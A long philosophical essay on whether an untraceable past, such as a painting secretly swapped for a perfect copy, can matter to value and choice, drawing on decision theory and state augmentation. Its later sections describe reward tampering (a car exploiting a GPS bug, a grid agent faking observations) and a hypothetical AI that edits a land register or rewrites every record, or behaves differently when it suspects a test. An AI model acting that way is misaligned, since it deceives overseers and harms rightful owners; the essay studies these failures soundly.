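### Whether one can think about a past that left no trace

In Yudkowsky's *Causal Reference* (2012), this difficulty arises for a universe that runs as a computer program. The programmer has added two variables, each with two possible values, that nothing inside the universe can detect. Whenever a certain person sneezes, one variable takes its second value and the other takes its first. That person, who knows nothing of the program, happens to wonder whether there is a variable that becomes 1 with every sneeze. Nothing determines which variable the thought is about, or which value counts as 1. A thought about the sun is different, because the sun causes the brightness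 and warmth that made people think of it, so we can trace the thought back to the sun.

The label in the model is shorthand for a path, and the events along the path are causes. The painter's work produced the canvas, and the canvas and its reputation produced people's thoughts about that work, so those thoughts refer to something. A preference for originals therefore has definite content, which it would lack if being the original were like one of the sneeze variables.

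The fire is a harder case, because it left no mark on anybody's thoughts. A commenter on *Causal Reference* raised the same problem with Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die by fixed rules, and different pasts can lead to the same present. Another commenter explained that a live cell with no neighbours dies at the next step, so a pattern may have infinitely many possible predecessors that differ only in isolated cells far from anything else. Replies disagreed about whether a creature living on the grid would be right to think that one of those predecessors was the real one. One recommended accepting that the past is ambiguous, unless one candidate is far more likely than the others as a starting point. Another held that there is a fact of the matter even if nobody can know it. On this view the sneeze variables are a poor comparison, because the past has a structure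 that gives statements about it something definite to refer to.

The second reply seems right. Yudkowsky accepts that people can talk about a spaceship that has crossed the cosmological horizon, from beyond which no signal can ever reach them, because they saw the ship being built and know from other observations that matter doesn't just vanish. Similarly, the sentence "there was a fire in this room last night" relies on a concept of fire that people learned from fires that did leave traces, and it identifies the place and time by their relation to here and now. Yudkowsky's *The Fabric of Real Things* gives the more extreme example of the claim that particles at the centre of the Sun briefly formed a chocolate cake on 22 March 2003. We can never test this claim, but it is meaningful and false. Likewise, nobody can find out whether the fire happened, but people can still wonder about it and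 hope that it did not.

### Caring about what one can neither affect nor detect

A preference can have definite content without being reasonable, so future exclusivity could still be true. The objection that people care about many things that will never affect them does not refute it. *Belief in the Implied Invisible* describes a colony ship bound for a supercluster so distant that, by the time it arrives, the expansion of the universe will prevent the colonists from ever sending a message back. Many people would still consider the colonists' happiness a good reason to launch the ship. That happiness lies in the future of the launch, so valuing it is consistent with future exclusivity. The example counts only against the narrower view that we should care about nothing beyond our own possible experience.

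A commenter on *Belief in the Implied Invisible* described a sealed box that tortures a person for fifty years and then automatically destroys all the evidence. Suppose the world ends up exactly as it would have if the person had slept peacefully in the box the whole time. The two pasts now make no difference to the future, but hardly anyone would be indifferent between them. This is a fairly clear counterexample to future exclusivity and to the conclusion that value depends only on the present microstate.

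A defender of provenance value needs the stronger claim that a past event can change the value of something that comes later. The torture example doesn't establish this, because the torture was bad while it was going on, so adding up the values of successive states ranks the two histories correctly. Someone could accept the example and still deny that a copy on the wall today is worth any less than the original would have been.

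Kauppinen supports the stronger claim with the example of Sally, an architecture student who would be equally happy to win the Classical or the Modernist award. She tosses a coin, starts work on a project about rococo architecture, and comes up with a new theory of what unifies the style. The Classical judges are delighted and offer her their prize. The Modernist judges then offer her theirs, because she worked so hard and because they have never given it to anyone from her minority group. Both prizes would bring her the same opportunities. Kauppinen thinks it is reasonable for her to prefer the Classical one, even if a pill could make her forget everything that happened, because only that prize would be a response to what she had accomplished.

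It seems plausible to care about this, and it means that the past matters for more than its effects. But Sally's project still exists and the judges remember it, so the present microstate contains ample evidence of what she did, and a function of microstates alone could also favour the Classical prize. The example would need a second Sally, who had done no work, in a world that had since come to match the first one exactly, to also count against the argument's conclusion. Intuitions about that case are probably weaker.

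Defenders of future exclusivity might reply that an undetectable difference in the past cannot make anyone's life go better. *Hidden Desires* (Yu, 2022) discusses a related problem for the theory that people's lives go well to the extent that they get what they want. In an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man meets a sick stranger and strongly wants the stranger to recover. The stranger does recover, but the man never learns of it. It would be odd to say that the recovery improved the man's life. It would also be odd to say that someone who wants Napoleon's favourite colour to have been blue has a better life if it was.

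But these examples are a problem for the theory only because people can want such things. Even if a collector gains nothing from the canvas being the original, they may still have a reason to want it to be. The claim about benefit is also doubtful in some cases. Yu compares two businessmen who want love and respect but have no belief about whether they get them. Their lives are alike except that people love and respect only one of them, and Yu thinks that man's life is better.

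Future exclusivity may appeal to people partly because nobody can change the past. David Hume wrote in 1739 that, as our actions cannot alter the past, it is not strange that the past never determines the will. Latham, Miller and colleagues (2020), in *Future bias in action*, note that people often quote this remark without the next sentence, in which Hume says that the question is still open for the passions. So Hume had explained why the past doesn't guide choices, but not why people feel less strongly about it.

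Latham and colleagues surveyed 1,462 people about future bias, the tendency to prefer pleasant experiences in the future and unpleasant ones in the past. The bias was weaker but still substantial in imaginary scenarios where participants could affect their own past experiences, so the inability to change the past seems to explain part of it. At least some participants gave past experiences less weight rather than none. The paper also cites an earlier study in which most people were biased towards the future about their own pleasures and pains, but not about events they would not directly experience. The burning of a painting in an empty room is an event of the second kind, so future exclusivity has little support even as a description of how people think about provenance.

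Future exclusivity also has an awkward consequence for someone standing next to the copying machine. In the evening, before the fire, this person can have a good reason to prevent it. By morning, on this view, they have no reason to prefer that the fire had never happened, even if they watched the machine all night and learned nothing unexpected. A defender could answer that regret is pointless when nothing can be done. That may well be so, but a person can stop regretting the fire and still think it would have been better if the painting had survived.

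## When a fixed past can change which act is best

The morning after the fire, the person who watched the copying machine can still choose whether to keep the picture or sell it. Both options follow the same night, so the night's value seems to count equally toward each and cancel out. If the past always cancelled out in this way, provenance could affect how people judge the world but never what they should do next.

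With p for the past, m for the present state and f for a future, the expected utility of an act a is

EU(a | p) = Σ P(f | m, a) × U(p, f)

As before, the past p can affect which act is best only through the utilities. Suppose the utility of a history with past p and future f is a sum, U(p, f) = A(p) + B(f). Then A(p) adds the same amount to the expected utility of every act, so the best act is the one with the highest expected B, whatever the past. If U is not such a sum, two agents in the same microstate with the same options may have different best acts because their pasts differ.

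In *Teleology, Consequentialism, and the Past* (1988), Peter Vallentyne set out the conditions under which a fixed past can change which act is best. The paper concerns teleological theories, on which an act is permissible if and only if no alternative has a better outcome. Vallentyne asks whether such a theory can be past-regarding, meaning that whether an act is permissible can depend on what happened before it.

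### What an outcome includes

Vallentyne distinguishes five things that people might mean by an act's outcome. The broadest is the whole world scenario, a complete history that includes everything that has happened and everything that would happen if the agent performed the act. The narrowest is the avoidable future, which includes only later events that the agent could prevent by acting differently. For someone deciding whether to sell a picture, tomorrow's sunrise belongs to the whole world scenario but not to the avoidable future.

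Vallentyne points out that a theory which ranks only consequences leaves out past promises. Suppose Nadia promised last week to water a neighbour's plants today but would rather go to the beach. The neighbour has forgotten the promise, and Nadia would feel no guilt about breaking it. Omar has the same two options with the same results but never promised anything. The futures Nadia can bring about or avoid match Omar's, so a theory based only on those futures must treat the two cases alike.

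Nadia's trip to the beach would break a promise and Omar's would not, because of something that happened last week. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines the consequences of an act as the act itself and everything it causes, so perhaps breaking a promise can count as a consequence. But describing Nadia's trip as a broken promise makes a fact about the past part of the outcome.

### Why the past can still drop out

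A preference over whole histories can count the past without letting it affect which act is best. Someone who ranks lives by their total pleasure counts last year's pleasure, but it adds the same amount to every option still open. More generally, when a utility function is separable, the part that two histories share doesn't affect which one ranks higher.

The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* applies this idea to time streams, which are lists such as ⟨1, 10, −1, 2⟩ that give a person's pleasure on successive days. Preferences between streams are strongly separable if the ranking of streams that differ on some days never depends on the days on which they agree. Gérard Debreu proved in 1960 that complete and transitive preferences over lists with at least three entries have an additive representation if and only if they are strongly separable. (There is a further technical condition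 if the number of possible lists is uncountably infinite.) The utility of a stream is then a sum with one term for each day:

U(⟨p₁, p₂, …, pₙ⟩) = V₁(p₁) + V₂(p₂) + … + Vₙ(pₙ)

If three days have passed, the first three terms are the same for every option, and only the rest can affect the choice.

One of the textbook's exercises describes preferences that fail this test. Four friends would rather all have the same amount of pleasure, so ⟨2, 2, 2, 2⟩ is better than ⟨2, 2, 2, 8⟩, and ⟨8, 8, 8, 8⟩ is better than ⟨8, 8, 8, 2⟩. The numbers can also represent four days in one person's life. After three days at 2, this person chooses a fourth day at 2 over a day at 8, but after three days at 8, they choose another 8. The preference is strange because it means turning down pleasure for the sake of evenness, but it is consistent, and the past determines which choice is best.

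Strong separability requires more than is necessary to make the past irrelevant to a choice, because it also rules out interactions between what happens tomorrow and what happens the day after. When the choice is between futures that involve no uncertainty, the past is irrelevant as long as the preference ranking of those futures is the same after every past.

When choices involve risk, the past can change which act is best even if it never changes how a person ranks certain futures. Let p be a person's past pleasure, f their future pleasure, and U(p, f) = √(p + f). More future pleasure is always better, whatever the past. Suppose the person can have 16 units for certain or toss a fair coin for 36 units or nothing. If p is 0, the certain option has a utility of √16 = 4, and the coin has an expected utility of (0 + 6)/2 = 3. If p is 64, the certain option has a utility of √80, or about 8.94,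 and the coin has an expected utility of (8 + 10)/2 = 9. The person should take the 16 units in the first case and toss the coin in the second. The past is irrelevant to all such choices only if changing it does no more than multiply the utilities of all futures by the same positive constant and add the same constant to each.

### Historical theories of the good

Vallentyne's other condition is therefore that the theory of the good must be historical, so that which of two futures is better can depend on the past they share. In an example adapted from his, Xenia had X units of wellbeing at the first of two times and Yusuf had Y. The agent now chooses between future f, in which Xenia gets 100 and Yusuf 200, and future g, in which Xenia gets 200 and Yusuf 100.

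| Past | Future | Xenia's life | Yusuf's life | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X = 200, Y = 100 | f | 300 | 300 | 0 |
| X = 200, Y = 100 | g | 400 | 200 | 200 |
| X = 100, Y = 200 | f | 200 | 400 | 200 |
| X = 100, Y = 200 | g | 300 | 300 | 0 |

Someone who wants people to have equally good lives should choose f if X is 200 and Y is 100, and g if X is 100 and Y is 200. The best act therefore depends on the past, even though no act can change it. A utilitarian is indifferent between f and g in both cases, because the total is always 600.

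Some concerns with equality are not historical, however. Suppose an egalitarian wants people to be equally well off at each moment, and measures how bad a history is by adding the gaps at the two times. The gap is 100 at both times in all four rows. So although this egalitarian evaluates whole histories, they have no reason to ask who was better off before.

Fixed facts about the future can also affect which act is best. If the 200 and 100 were pensions that Xenia and Yusuf were certain to receive next year, whatever the agent did, they would matter to the choice in the same way. A theory that ranked only avoidable futures would overlook them too, because they would not be part of the avoidable future.

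The painting has the same structure. Marta and Paul both prefer a history in which they make an original and keep it to one in which they buy a copy and keep it:

u(makes the original, keeps it) > u(buys a copy, keeps it)

Each of them could also sell the picture, at the same price whether it is an original or a perfect copy. Suppose their utilities are as follows:

| Past | Act | Marta | Paul |
|---|---|---|---|
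| Makes the original | Keeps it | 10 | 10 |
| Makes the original | Sells it | 6 | 6 |
| Buys a copy | Keeps it | 4 | 4 |
| Buys a copy | Sells it | 0 | 6 |

For Marta, keeping the picture is worth 4 more than selling it, whichever past she has. She thinks it is better to have painted something than to have bought a copy, so having painted the picture adds 6 to the value of both options. Her utility function is separable, so her preference between pasts doesn't affect what she should do now. Paul values keeping an original at 10, keeping a copy at 4, and selling either one at 6, so he should keep an original but sell a copy.

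So for provenance to be relevant to action, the gap in value between keeping and selling must depend on the past, which the inequality above does not guarantee. Marta could think the burning of an original, much like the torture in the sealed box, was bad while it lasted but left the value of later things unchanged. Only someone like Paul thinks how a picture came about affects how good it is to have it later.

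The two pasts in Paul's case need not leave different traces. Even if they lead to the same microstate, keeping is best after one and selling is best after the other. What Paul believes about his past is then a separate question from what his past was.

Vallentyne adds that his two conditions, that outcomes include the past and that the theory of the good be historical, are necessary but not strictly sufficient for the past to affect which act is best. If the price fell so far that selling the picture was worth only 3 to Paul, whether it was an original or a copy, he should keep it in both cases. His preferences would still be historical, but the past would not affect this choice. Under some historical theories this could be true of every choice, because the past affects only the ranking of options that are never the best available.

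### Culmination outcomes and comprehensive outcomes

In *Maximization and the Act of Choice* (1997), the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen draws a related distinction, though not specifically to deal with the past. He argues that people's preferences may depend on how a choice is made, including who makes it. A guest may be delighted if the host hands them the last slice of cake but unwilling to take it themselves, even though they would end up with the cake either way.

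Sen distinguishes the culmination outcome, which is only the final result, from the comprehensive outcome, which also includes the actions and processes that led to it. Qizilbash (2021), in *On "Consequentialism" and the Capability Approach*, quotes Sen's example of a presidential candidate who says it matters not just to win the election but to win it fairly. Winning is the culmination outcome, and the comprehensive outcome also includes whether the candidate won fairly.

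Considering how two states came about can reverse their ranking. Qizilbash adapts an example of Sen's that assumes women would outlive men without discrimination. In one state there is no discrimination, and a woman can expect to live 77 years and a man 71. In another, discrimination has shortened the woman's life expectancy, and both can expect to live 74 years. Since the total is 148 years in each state, someone who looks only at life expectancies and gives some weight to equality will favour the state with discrimination. Considering how those life expectancies came about gives a reason to favour the other state, and Qizilbash reads Sen as holding that non-discrimination typically matters more in such cases.

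Most of these processes are still open when the agent chooses. A candidate who wants to win fairly can decide how to campaign, so the fairness of the campaign is part of the avoidable future. The case is harder when the process is over, as when a president who has won by a fraud that nobody will ever discover is deciding whether to resign. The comprehensive outcomes of resigning and of serving the full term both include the fraud, so it affects the decision only if it makes serving worse by more than it makes resigning worse. It plausibly does, because serving would mean using power to which the president has no right, while resigning would give it up. But this is a further claim about value, beyond the decision to describe outcomes comprehensively. Someone could accept Sen's wider notion of an outcome and still evaluate the election as Marta evaluates the painting.

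### Is this still consequentialism?

A critic may object that such a theory is no longer consequentialist. The name suggests that only an act's effects count, and no act affects its own past.

Vallentyne replies by separating consequentialism from teleology. If consequentialist theories rank only consequences, the critic is right that a past-regarding theory cannot be consequentialist. But a theory that ranks whole histories can still be teleological, because it can require agents to choose the act with the best outcome. The objection gives no reason to think that such a theory is mistaken or incoherent.

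Sen cares even less about the word, and in a passage that Qizilbash quotes, he calls it a "subsidiary and rather uninteresting issue" whether this way of evaluating acts counts as consequentialism. The word matters more to Qizilbash because it has caused confusion about Sen's own work. The economist Kotaro Suzumura wrote in 2000 that Sen was still working within consequentialism, but concluded in a later paper that Sen's approach had a non-consequentialist basis. Qizilbash therefore calls a theory narrowly consequentialist if it considers only culmination outcomes and broadly consequentialist if it considers only comprehensive ones. Sen's approach is then compatible only with the broad kind. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who is less attracted to consequentialism than Sen is, also treats Sen's view as a version of it in a contribution to *Symposium on Amartya Sen's Philosophy*.

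Sen seems right that little depends on the word. A more substantive question is whether everyone who cares about the past should want to maximise the value of histories. Nozick's theory of justice is a good test. In 1979 Sen used it as an example of a view that is not purely about outcomes, because it is concerned with how the current state of affairs came about. If outcomes include the past, that concern no longer sets the theory apart, but its treatment of rights still does. Suppose a person can prevent two thefts only by committing one. If each theft counts against a history, and people should choose the best history, then the person should steal. Nozick treated rights as constraints on what a person may do, so on his view the person may not steal even to prevent more stealing.

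A maximiser could reproduce Nozick's verdicts fairly well by ranking histories differently for each agent, so that a person's own thefts count for more than other people's. But this would give up the idea that everyone should aim at the same best history.

Old buildings raise a similar problem. G. A. Cohen, who wanted to keep his eraser, also defended a more general conservatism, on which people should, within limits, keep some valuable things they already have even when something more valuable could replace them. Sass, in *Value Conservatism and Its Challenge to Consequentialism*, asks whether a maximiser can accommodate this view. A maximiser can easily handle many of the cases. If historical significance adds to a building's final value, an old building may be worth more than a convenient new one, in which case a maximiser will keep it. On this approach the building's history can change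 which act is best, but other considerations, such as a serious fire hazard and a large repair bill, can outweigh it.

Sass then supposes that the old building and its replacement are equally valuable after all costs and benefits are counted. It still seems fitting to regret destroying the old building more than failing to build the new one. If that reflects a stronger reason to preserve the old building, the reason should still hold when the new one is better by, say, 0.001 units of value. A maximiser cannot accept this, but can reply that people who want to keep the old building think it is more valuable, despite what the example stipulates. Sass considers this reply a serious difficulty but prefers explanations based on respect for a shared heritage or the virtue of having the right connection with it.

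The maximiser could also count the demolition of a valued building as a bad event in the history. That would favour whichever building already stands, much as Cohen does, because keeping it avoids a demolition. But it would also favour demolishing one historic building to save two others like it, and Cohen's conservatism doesn't obviously support that. He thought people fail to value what they have if they would give it up for anything slightly better, and someone could accept this without wanting to minimise the number of demolitions.

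## How an agent that sees only the present can act on the past

Paul should keep the picture if it is an original and sell it if it is a copy, even if both pasts lead to the same microstate. But he can't look at the past. He has only his memory, the picture and any papers that came with it, and these are all the same if the microstate is the same, so it is not obvious how his preference could affect what he does.

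This problem came up on the online forum LessWrong, in the comments on *The VNM independence axiom ignores the value of information*. One commenter would rather earn $100 than receive it as a gift, and would rather receive it as a gift than steal it, despite ending up with $100 in each case. The commenter added a version in which the victim of the theft loses no money overall. She thinks she has mislaid the $100, searches an old coat and finds another $100 that she would never otherwise have found.

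A second commenter doubted that this preference was about history. Perhaps the first commenter just wanted to remember earning the money and wanted other people to remember it that way too, and memories are part of the present. The second commenter dropped this argument because debating someone else's motives seemed unproductive, and instead made a claim about behaviour. Everything an agent knows about the past is contained in its present self, so for any agent that cares about the past, there is another that cares only about the present and the future and makes all the same decisions.

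The first commenter replied that this only shows someone could deceive them. If they could never detect the trick, they would act exactly as if they had succeeded, but they still wouldn't have got what they really wanted.

### Matching an agent's choices

The claim about behaviour can be made precise. Let k be everything in an agent's mind when it chooses, including its memories and what it currently perceives. The expected utility of an act a is then

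W(k, a) = Σ P(p, f | k, a) × U(p, f)

where the sum runs over every past p and future f that the agent considers possible. The result depends only on k and a. A second agent could have a table of the values of W, choose whichever act scores highest, and attach no value to the past.

Suppose Paul isn't sure whether he made his picture or bought a copy, and let q be his probability that he made it. Keeping the picture is worth 10 to him if he made it and 4 if it's a copy, so the expected utility of keeping it is 10q + 4(1 − q), or 4 + 6q. Selling it is worth 6, so he prefers to keep it when q is above one third. Someone who didn't care about the past, but liked to keep pictures whenever q was above one third, would make the same choice.

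This is true, but it doesn't show that Paul's preference is really about his own state of mind. The threshold of one third comes from the values he gives to different histories, and without those values it would be a strange threshold to care about.

Matching what an agent does is also easier than matching what it would accept. Suppose a night porter passes through two rooms and must use the left bolt in one and the right bolt in the other, in either order. No fixed payment for each bolt in each room can express this task. If left-then-right and right-then-left both pay 10 in total, the four payments add up to 20. The two wrong routines, left-then-left and right-then-right, draw on the same four payments, so their totals also add up to 20, and at least one of them pays 10 or more. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* gives a task of this form as an example that no reward based on the current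 state and action can express.

Fixed payments could still reproduce the behaviour of a porter who always goes left-then-right, but they would not capture the porter's view that right-then-left is equally good and the other two routines are wrong. The difficulty disappears if the porter's state includes a memory of the first bolt, because the payment in the second room can then depend on that memory. The LessWrong commenter's "present self" also includes memories, so this example does not refute the claim about behaviour. But if the porter's memory is inaccurate, a payment that depends on it is no longer a good substitute for one that depends on what the porter did.

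### Choosing before the records change

Sometimes an agent can choose what it will later remember. Suppose a dealer has an original painting and a perfect copy, and the agent knows which is which. Under option A, the agent takes the original home and the dealer burns the copy. Under option B, the agent takes the copy home and the dealer burns the original. A machine then rewrites every record and the agent's memory, so that by the next morning the world is atom for atom the same as it would have been under option A.

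| Option | Picture taken home | What the agent remembers next morning | Utility over end states | Utility over histories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Original | Taking the original | 10 | 10 |
| B | Copy | Taking the original | 10 | 4 |

An agent with a utility function over end states is indifferent between A and B, so the smallest bribe would get it to choose B. The agent with the history-based function chooses A and would turn down a small bribe. An observer could tell the two agents apart by their choices, although neither agent could tell afterwards from the state of the world which option it had taken.

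The second agent may just dislike having false memories. We can remove most of this motive by running the machine under both options, so that under A it replaces the agent's memory with an identical one. If the agent also doesn't mind being wrong about which picture it has, the only remaining reason to prefer one crate to the other is that a painter worked on its contents years ago.

The claim about behaviour can hold even in this case, but only in a weak form. In the evening, an agent with no interest in the past could still choose A because it wants whichever picture it now remembers as the original. By morning, the copy will satisfy the same rule. If the agent's goal in the evening were to satisfy the rule in the morning, it would be indifferent between A and B. To match the history-based agent at both times, it has to follow its memory whenever it chooses, but not care which memory it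 has later. An agent would treat its memory this way if it were using it as evidence of something else.

Another commenter in the same thread said that if your goal is not to be a thief, expected utility theory recommends that you don't steal. Such a goal affects the decision before the theft, whatever the thief would remember later. Concern for the colonists in *Belief in the Implied Invisible* can affect the decision to launch their ship in the same way.

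Option B resembles a known problem in reinforcement learning. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes a self-driving car that finds a bug in its GPS receiver and uses it to appear to be at its destination, so it stops driving. In another example, an agent on a grid can see four squares at a time and gets a reward for each diamond in its latest view of a goal area. By visiting a certain square, it can add a fake diamond to its view, like a small picture taped to a camera lens. It gets the most reward by filling all four squares of its view with fakes and then going to the goal area.

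A reward that depends on the whole history of actions and observations can avoid this. In the diamond example, it could reward the agent only for moving one step up, then one step right, and then stopping. As the paper points out, it would usually be easier to program such a route directly. A useful reward function would have to reward success however the agent achieved it, which is harder.

However, a log of actions and observations is not the history of the world, and the machine in option B could rewrite the log too. The paper describes a related limit. Even a reward function that takes the whole history into account cannot penalise an agent that has replaced it. One remedy is for the agent to judge its plans by its current reward function. The agent that chooses A similarly applies its current utility function to what it expects to happen and ignores how satisfied it will feel in the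 morning.

An agent that wanted only to believe that it owned the original would not object to option B. Most people who care about such things seem to want more than the belief. Nagel (1970), in *Death*, considers the common remark that what you don't know can't hurt you, which implies that a man whose friends betray him and ridicule him behind his back suffers no misfortune unless it affects him. Nagel suggests that if betrayal is bad in itself, this would explain why people suffer when they discover it. Someone defending the remark could say instead that the suffering makes betrayal bad.

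The same point applies to the $100. A person who hates remembering a theft usually hates it because they think stealing was wrong. If they cared only about the memory, they should be as happy to have someone erase it as never to have stolen, and many people would not be.

### Beliefs about the past and the past itself

By the next morning, the agent can no longer choose between the crates. It has the same memories and the same picture whichever option it took, so if it has to decide whether to sell, it will decide the same way, or with the same probabilities if chance plays a part. It is less clear what the agent should believe about the picture.

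The philosopher Frank Arntzenius described a similar case in 2003, which Wolfgang Schwarz discusses in the 2008 talk *I'm certain that I went by the Mountains*. A fair coin determines whether you travel to Shangri La by the mountains or by the sea. You keep your memories of the journey if you go by the mountains, but if you go by the sea, guardians at the gate replace them with memories of the mountains. Arntzenius argued that even if you went by the mountains and were certain of it until you reached the gate, your confidence that you did should then fall to one half, because you would have the same memories either way.

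Schwarz replies that nothing unexpected happens at the gate, so staying confident is not irrational. He compares two robots that collect tennis balls and put them in baskets. One keeps information about where things are until it finds evidence against it. The other constantly erases its register and refills it from its sensors, so it forgets where a basket is as soon as it turns away. The first robot does its job much better. Schwarz concludes that what someone should believe can depend on evidence they used to have as well as evidence they have now.

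A commenter asked why the information in the first robot's register doesn't count as present evidence. The answer doesn't affect the argument about behaviour, because the register is part of the robot's present state and the robot can use only information that has affected that state.

In *Time-Slice Rationality*, Hedden defends a general principle of this kind about belief, on which your past attitudes affect what you ought to believe now only by affecting your present mental state. In one of Hedden's examples, a teletransporter in New York destroys a woman's body and creates two exact duplicates, one in Los Angeles and one in San Francisco. Hedden argues that we can work out what each duplicate should believe from their evidence without first deciding whether either of them is the woman from New York. That seems right, but either duplicate could still care a great deal about being her.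 The principle restricts what people should believe about the past, but it doesn't imply that the past isn't worth caring about.

What you should believe afterwards can also differ from what you should plan to believe. In *Shangri La Variations*, Schwarz supposes that you can choose in advance how your beliefs will change at the gate, but that your new beliefs cannot depend on your old ones. If you want your later beliefs to be accurate, you should plan to be confident that you came by the mountains if you are already on the mountain path, but plan to be unsure if you have to choose before the coin toss. Schwarz thinks that a traveller who carries out the first plan may know which way they came without evidence for it.

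Similarly, an agent that has chosen the original could plan to stay confident that it owns the original. If the machine leaves the agent's values and its memory of the dealer's offer intact, the agent may even have some evidence in the morning. Its memory of taking the original is worthless as evidence, but the agent can reason that an agent with its values would have chosen the original. An agent that was indifferent between the options cannot reason this way.

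Paul's beliefs about his past may be reasonable but wrong. Suppose he bought a copy, but a machine has left him 90 per cent sure that he made the picture himself. By his own estimate, keeping it is worth 4 + 6 × 0.9 = 9.4, so he keeps it. But a copy is worth 4 to him if he keeps it and 6 if he sells it. He should therefore sell the picture if what he should do depends on the past itself, but keep it if that depends on what he reasonably believes about the past.

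It would be unfair to call Paul irrational for keeping the picture, but a friend who knows about the machine could rightly tell him that he would do better to sell. The argument about behaviour shows that once an event is over, it can affect an agent's choices only through what is now in the agent's mind and surroundings. It doesn't settle which past would make a choice turn out well, and it gives the agent no reason to be indifferent about its past while it can still decide what that past will be.

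### Learning the record in place of the fact

Confusing the past with present evidence of it could have practical consequences when people train a machine to act on their values. Under a historical theory of property such as Nozick's, you might have to trace a house's ownership back to the beginning to find out who rightfully owns it. In practice, people look up the owner in a land register, which is part of the present.

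Suppose a developer trains a system to identify the owners of houses. In nearly all the training examples, the registered owner is also the rightful owner, so the system could fit the data either by tracing how people acquired their houses or by looking up the name in the register. If looking up the name is simpler for the system to represent, training may well produce that rule. The system's answers would mostly be right, but if it were told to make sure a house went to its rightful owner, it might just edit the register.

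A system that buys art for people who care about provenance could go wrong in the same way. If training rewards it when customers are satisfied, it may learn to make them believe they have an original. A copy with a convincing certificate would then satisfy them just as well, and might be cheaper.

A large language model can probably distinguish a registered owner from a rightful one, because its training text includes many accounts of forged deeds and stolen paintings. But its goals could still depend on who is registered as the owner rather than on who rightfully owns the property.

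To find out which rule a system has learned, the developer needs cases where the two rules give different answers:

| What happened to Clara's house | Name in the register | Answer if the rule is registration | Answer if the rule is rightful ownership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clara sold it to David, and a clerk recorded the sale | David | David | David |
| David forged a deed, and a clerk recorded it | David | David | Clara |
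| Clara sold it to David, but nobody recorded the sale | Clara | Clara | David |

No number of examples like the first would settle the question. The other two can settle it if whoever labels them knows what happened, but if the labels come from the register, the system will learn the wrong rule from them.

A forgery that can never be detected is an especially difficult case. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* notes that if a model learns only to predict future observations, keeping track of a fact helps it only if some possible observation could reveal that fact. Distinguishing forged deeds from sales helps the model predict court cases that expose forgeries. The distinction doesn't improve its predictions when no observation could reveal the forgery, so the developer would have to teach it in some other way.

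A system might also answer correctly about a forged entry in the register by using a more elaborate rule about records. It could have learned to compare the register with bank statements and the neighbours' memories, which are also part of the present. To test for this in a simulation, the developer can show the system what happened to the house and then change all the records together. If the system's answer depends on what happened even when every final record is the same, it is using more than those records. The system has to observe the events as they happen, because it couldn't pass this test by seeing only the final state.

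A choice like the one between the crates would give better evidence. The system could either return the house to Clara, with some difficulty, or easily rewrite every record, including its own memory, so that everyone believed David had bought it fairly. A system that cared only about the final records agreeing with each other would choose the easier option. If the system returned the house even though it expected that nobody would ever discover a rewrite, that would be fairly good evidence that it cared about what had happened. The evidence would be weaker if the system suspected a test, because it might then expect the developer to keep a record that the system could not rewrite.

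## Recording the relevant past in the state

The board alone does not show whether White may still castle in a half-finished chess game. That depends on whether White's king and rook have ever moved, and either piece may have moved and then returned to its starting square. A full list of the moves would show this, but so would one note for each rook recording whether White has lost the right to castle on that side.

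State augmentation adds a variable m to the state s to record the part of the past that matters. An agent that cares about the past can then often use a function V(s, m) in place of a utility function over whole histories.

Researchers in automated planning have studied this method since the 1990s. They call a reward non-Markovian if it depends on the sequence of states so far and not just on the current one. *Decision-Theoretic Planning with non-Markovian Rewards* (Thiébaux, Gretton and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of a care robot that should earn a reward for making sure that a patient takes a pill exactly once every eight hours. A simpler case is a reward for reaching a goal for the first time. If the original model has two states, "at the goal" and "elsewhere", adding one bit to record whether the robot has been at the goal before makes four states, and the robot earns the reward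 only in the one where it is at the goal and has not been there before.

Each expanded state must offer the same actions as the original state it came from, and those actions must lead to the same original states with the same probabilities. A plan for the larger model then yields exactly as much reward as the corresponding history-dependent plan in the original model. The record therefore has no physical effect, like the label that changed from "original" to "copy".

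### When two pasts count as the same

The Myhill–Nerode equivalence, from automata theory, gives the smallest record that suffices. An automaton reads a string of symbols and accepts or rejects it. Two strings are equivalent if, whenever the same symbols follow each, the automaton accepts both or rejects both, so it never needs to store which of the two it has read.

For utilities, we can replace acceptance with value. Let p and p′ be two pasts that lead to the same present state. They are equivalent if

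U(p, f) = U(p′, f) for every future f

The smallest record contains only the group of equivalent pasts to which the actual past belongs. This is enough, because the group and the future together determine the utility. The agent can also update the record without looking back. Suppose p and p′ are equivalent and the same event e follows each of them. Then for any later future f,

U(pe, f) = U(p, ef) = U(p′, ef) = U(p′e, f)

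so pe and p′e are equivalent too. No smaller record would do. If a record had the same entry for two pasts that were not equivalent, some future would have a different utility after each, and the record could not show which utility was correct.

These groups differ from Shalizi and Crutchfield's causal states, which put pasts together if they predict the same future, whatever that future is worth.

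A record can shrink as well as grow. In chess, a player may claim a draw when the same position comes up for the third time, so the players need a list of past positions. After a capture they can discard the list, because none of those positions can occur again.

An agent that only wants to choose well can sometimes record less of its past. Paul needs a record to decide whether to sell his picture, but Marta does not, because her past makes no difference to that choice. She can count the 6 points she gives to having painted the picture as a reward on the day she paints it, so no later reward has to depend on the past.

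### Two bits for the painting

For the painting, let the record consist of two bits. "Made by the artist" is 1 if the picture that first hung on the wall was the artist's own work. "Never swapped" is 1 until a machine burns the picture and puts a perfect copy in its place. An automaton updates the bits after each event:

| Event | Made by the artist | Never swapped | Is the artist's canvas on the wall? |
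|---|---|---|---|
| (Start: the wall is empty) | 0 | 1 | No |
| The artist hangs a new painting | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| A restorer cleans it | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| The machine swaps it for a copy | 1 | 0 | No |
| A new owner buys the picture | 1 | 0 | No |

If nobody had switched on the machine, the record would have ended as (1, 1), and the rest of the world could have been physically identical. A collector who values the original at 10 and the copy at 4 can now express these values as a function of the augmented state, with V(picture, 1, 1) = 10 and V(picture, 1, 0) = 4.

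This collector may not need both bits, which can be checked with Moore's algorithm, which *On the Average Complexity of Moore's State Minimization Algorithm* (2009) analyses. The algorithm first separates the entries that differ in value now, then those that could differ after one more event, then after two, and stops when a round separates nothing. Once a picture is on the wall, only (1, 1) stands for an original. No event can turn any of the other three combinations into an original, because the machine burns what it replaces. The next round therefore separates nothing, and a single bit for "the artist's own canvas" is enough.

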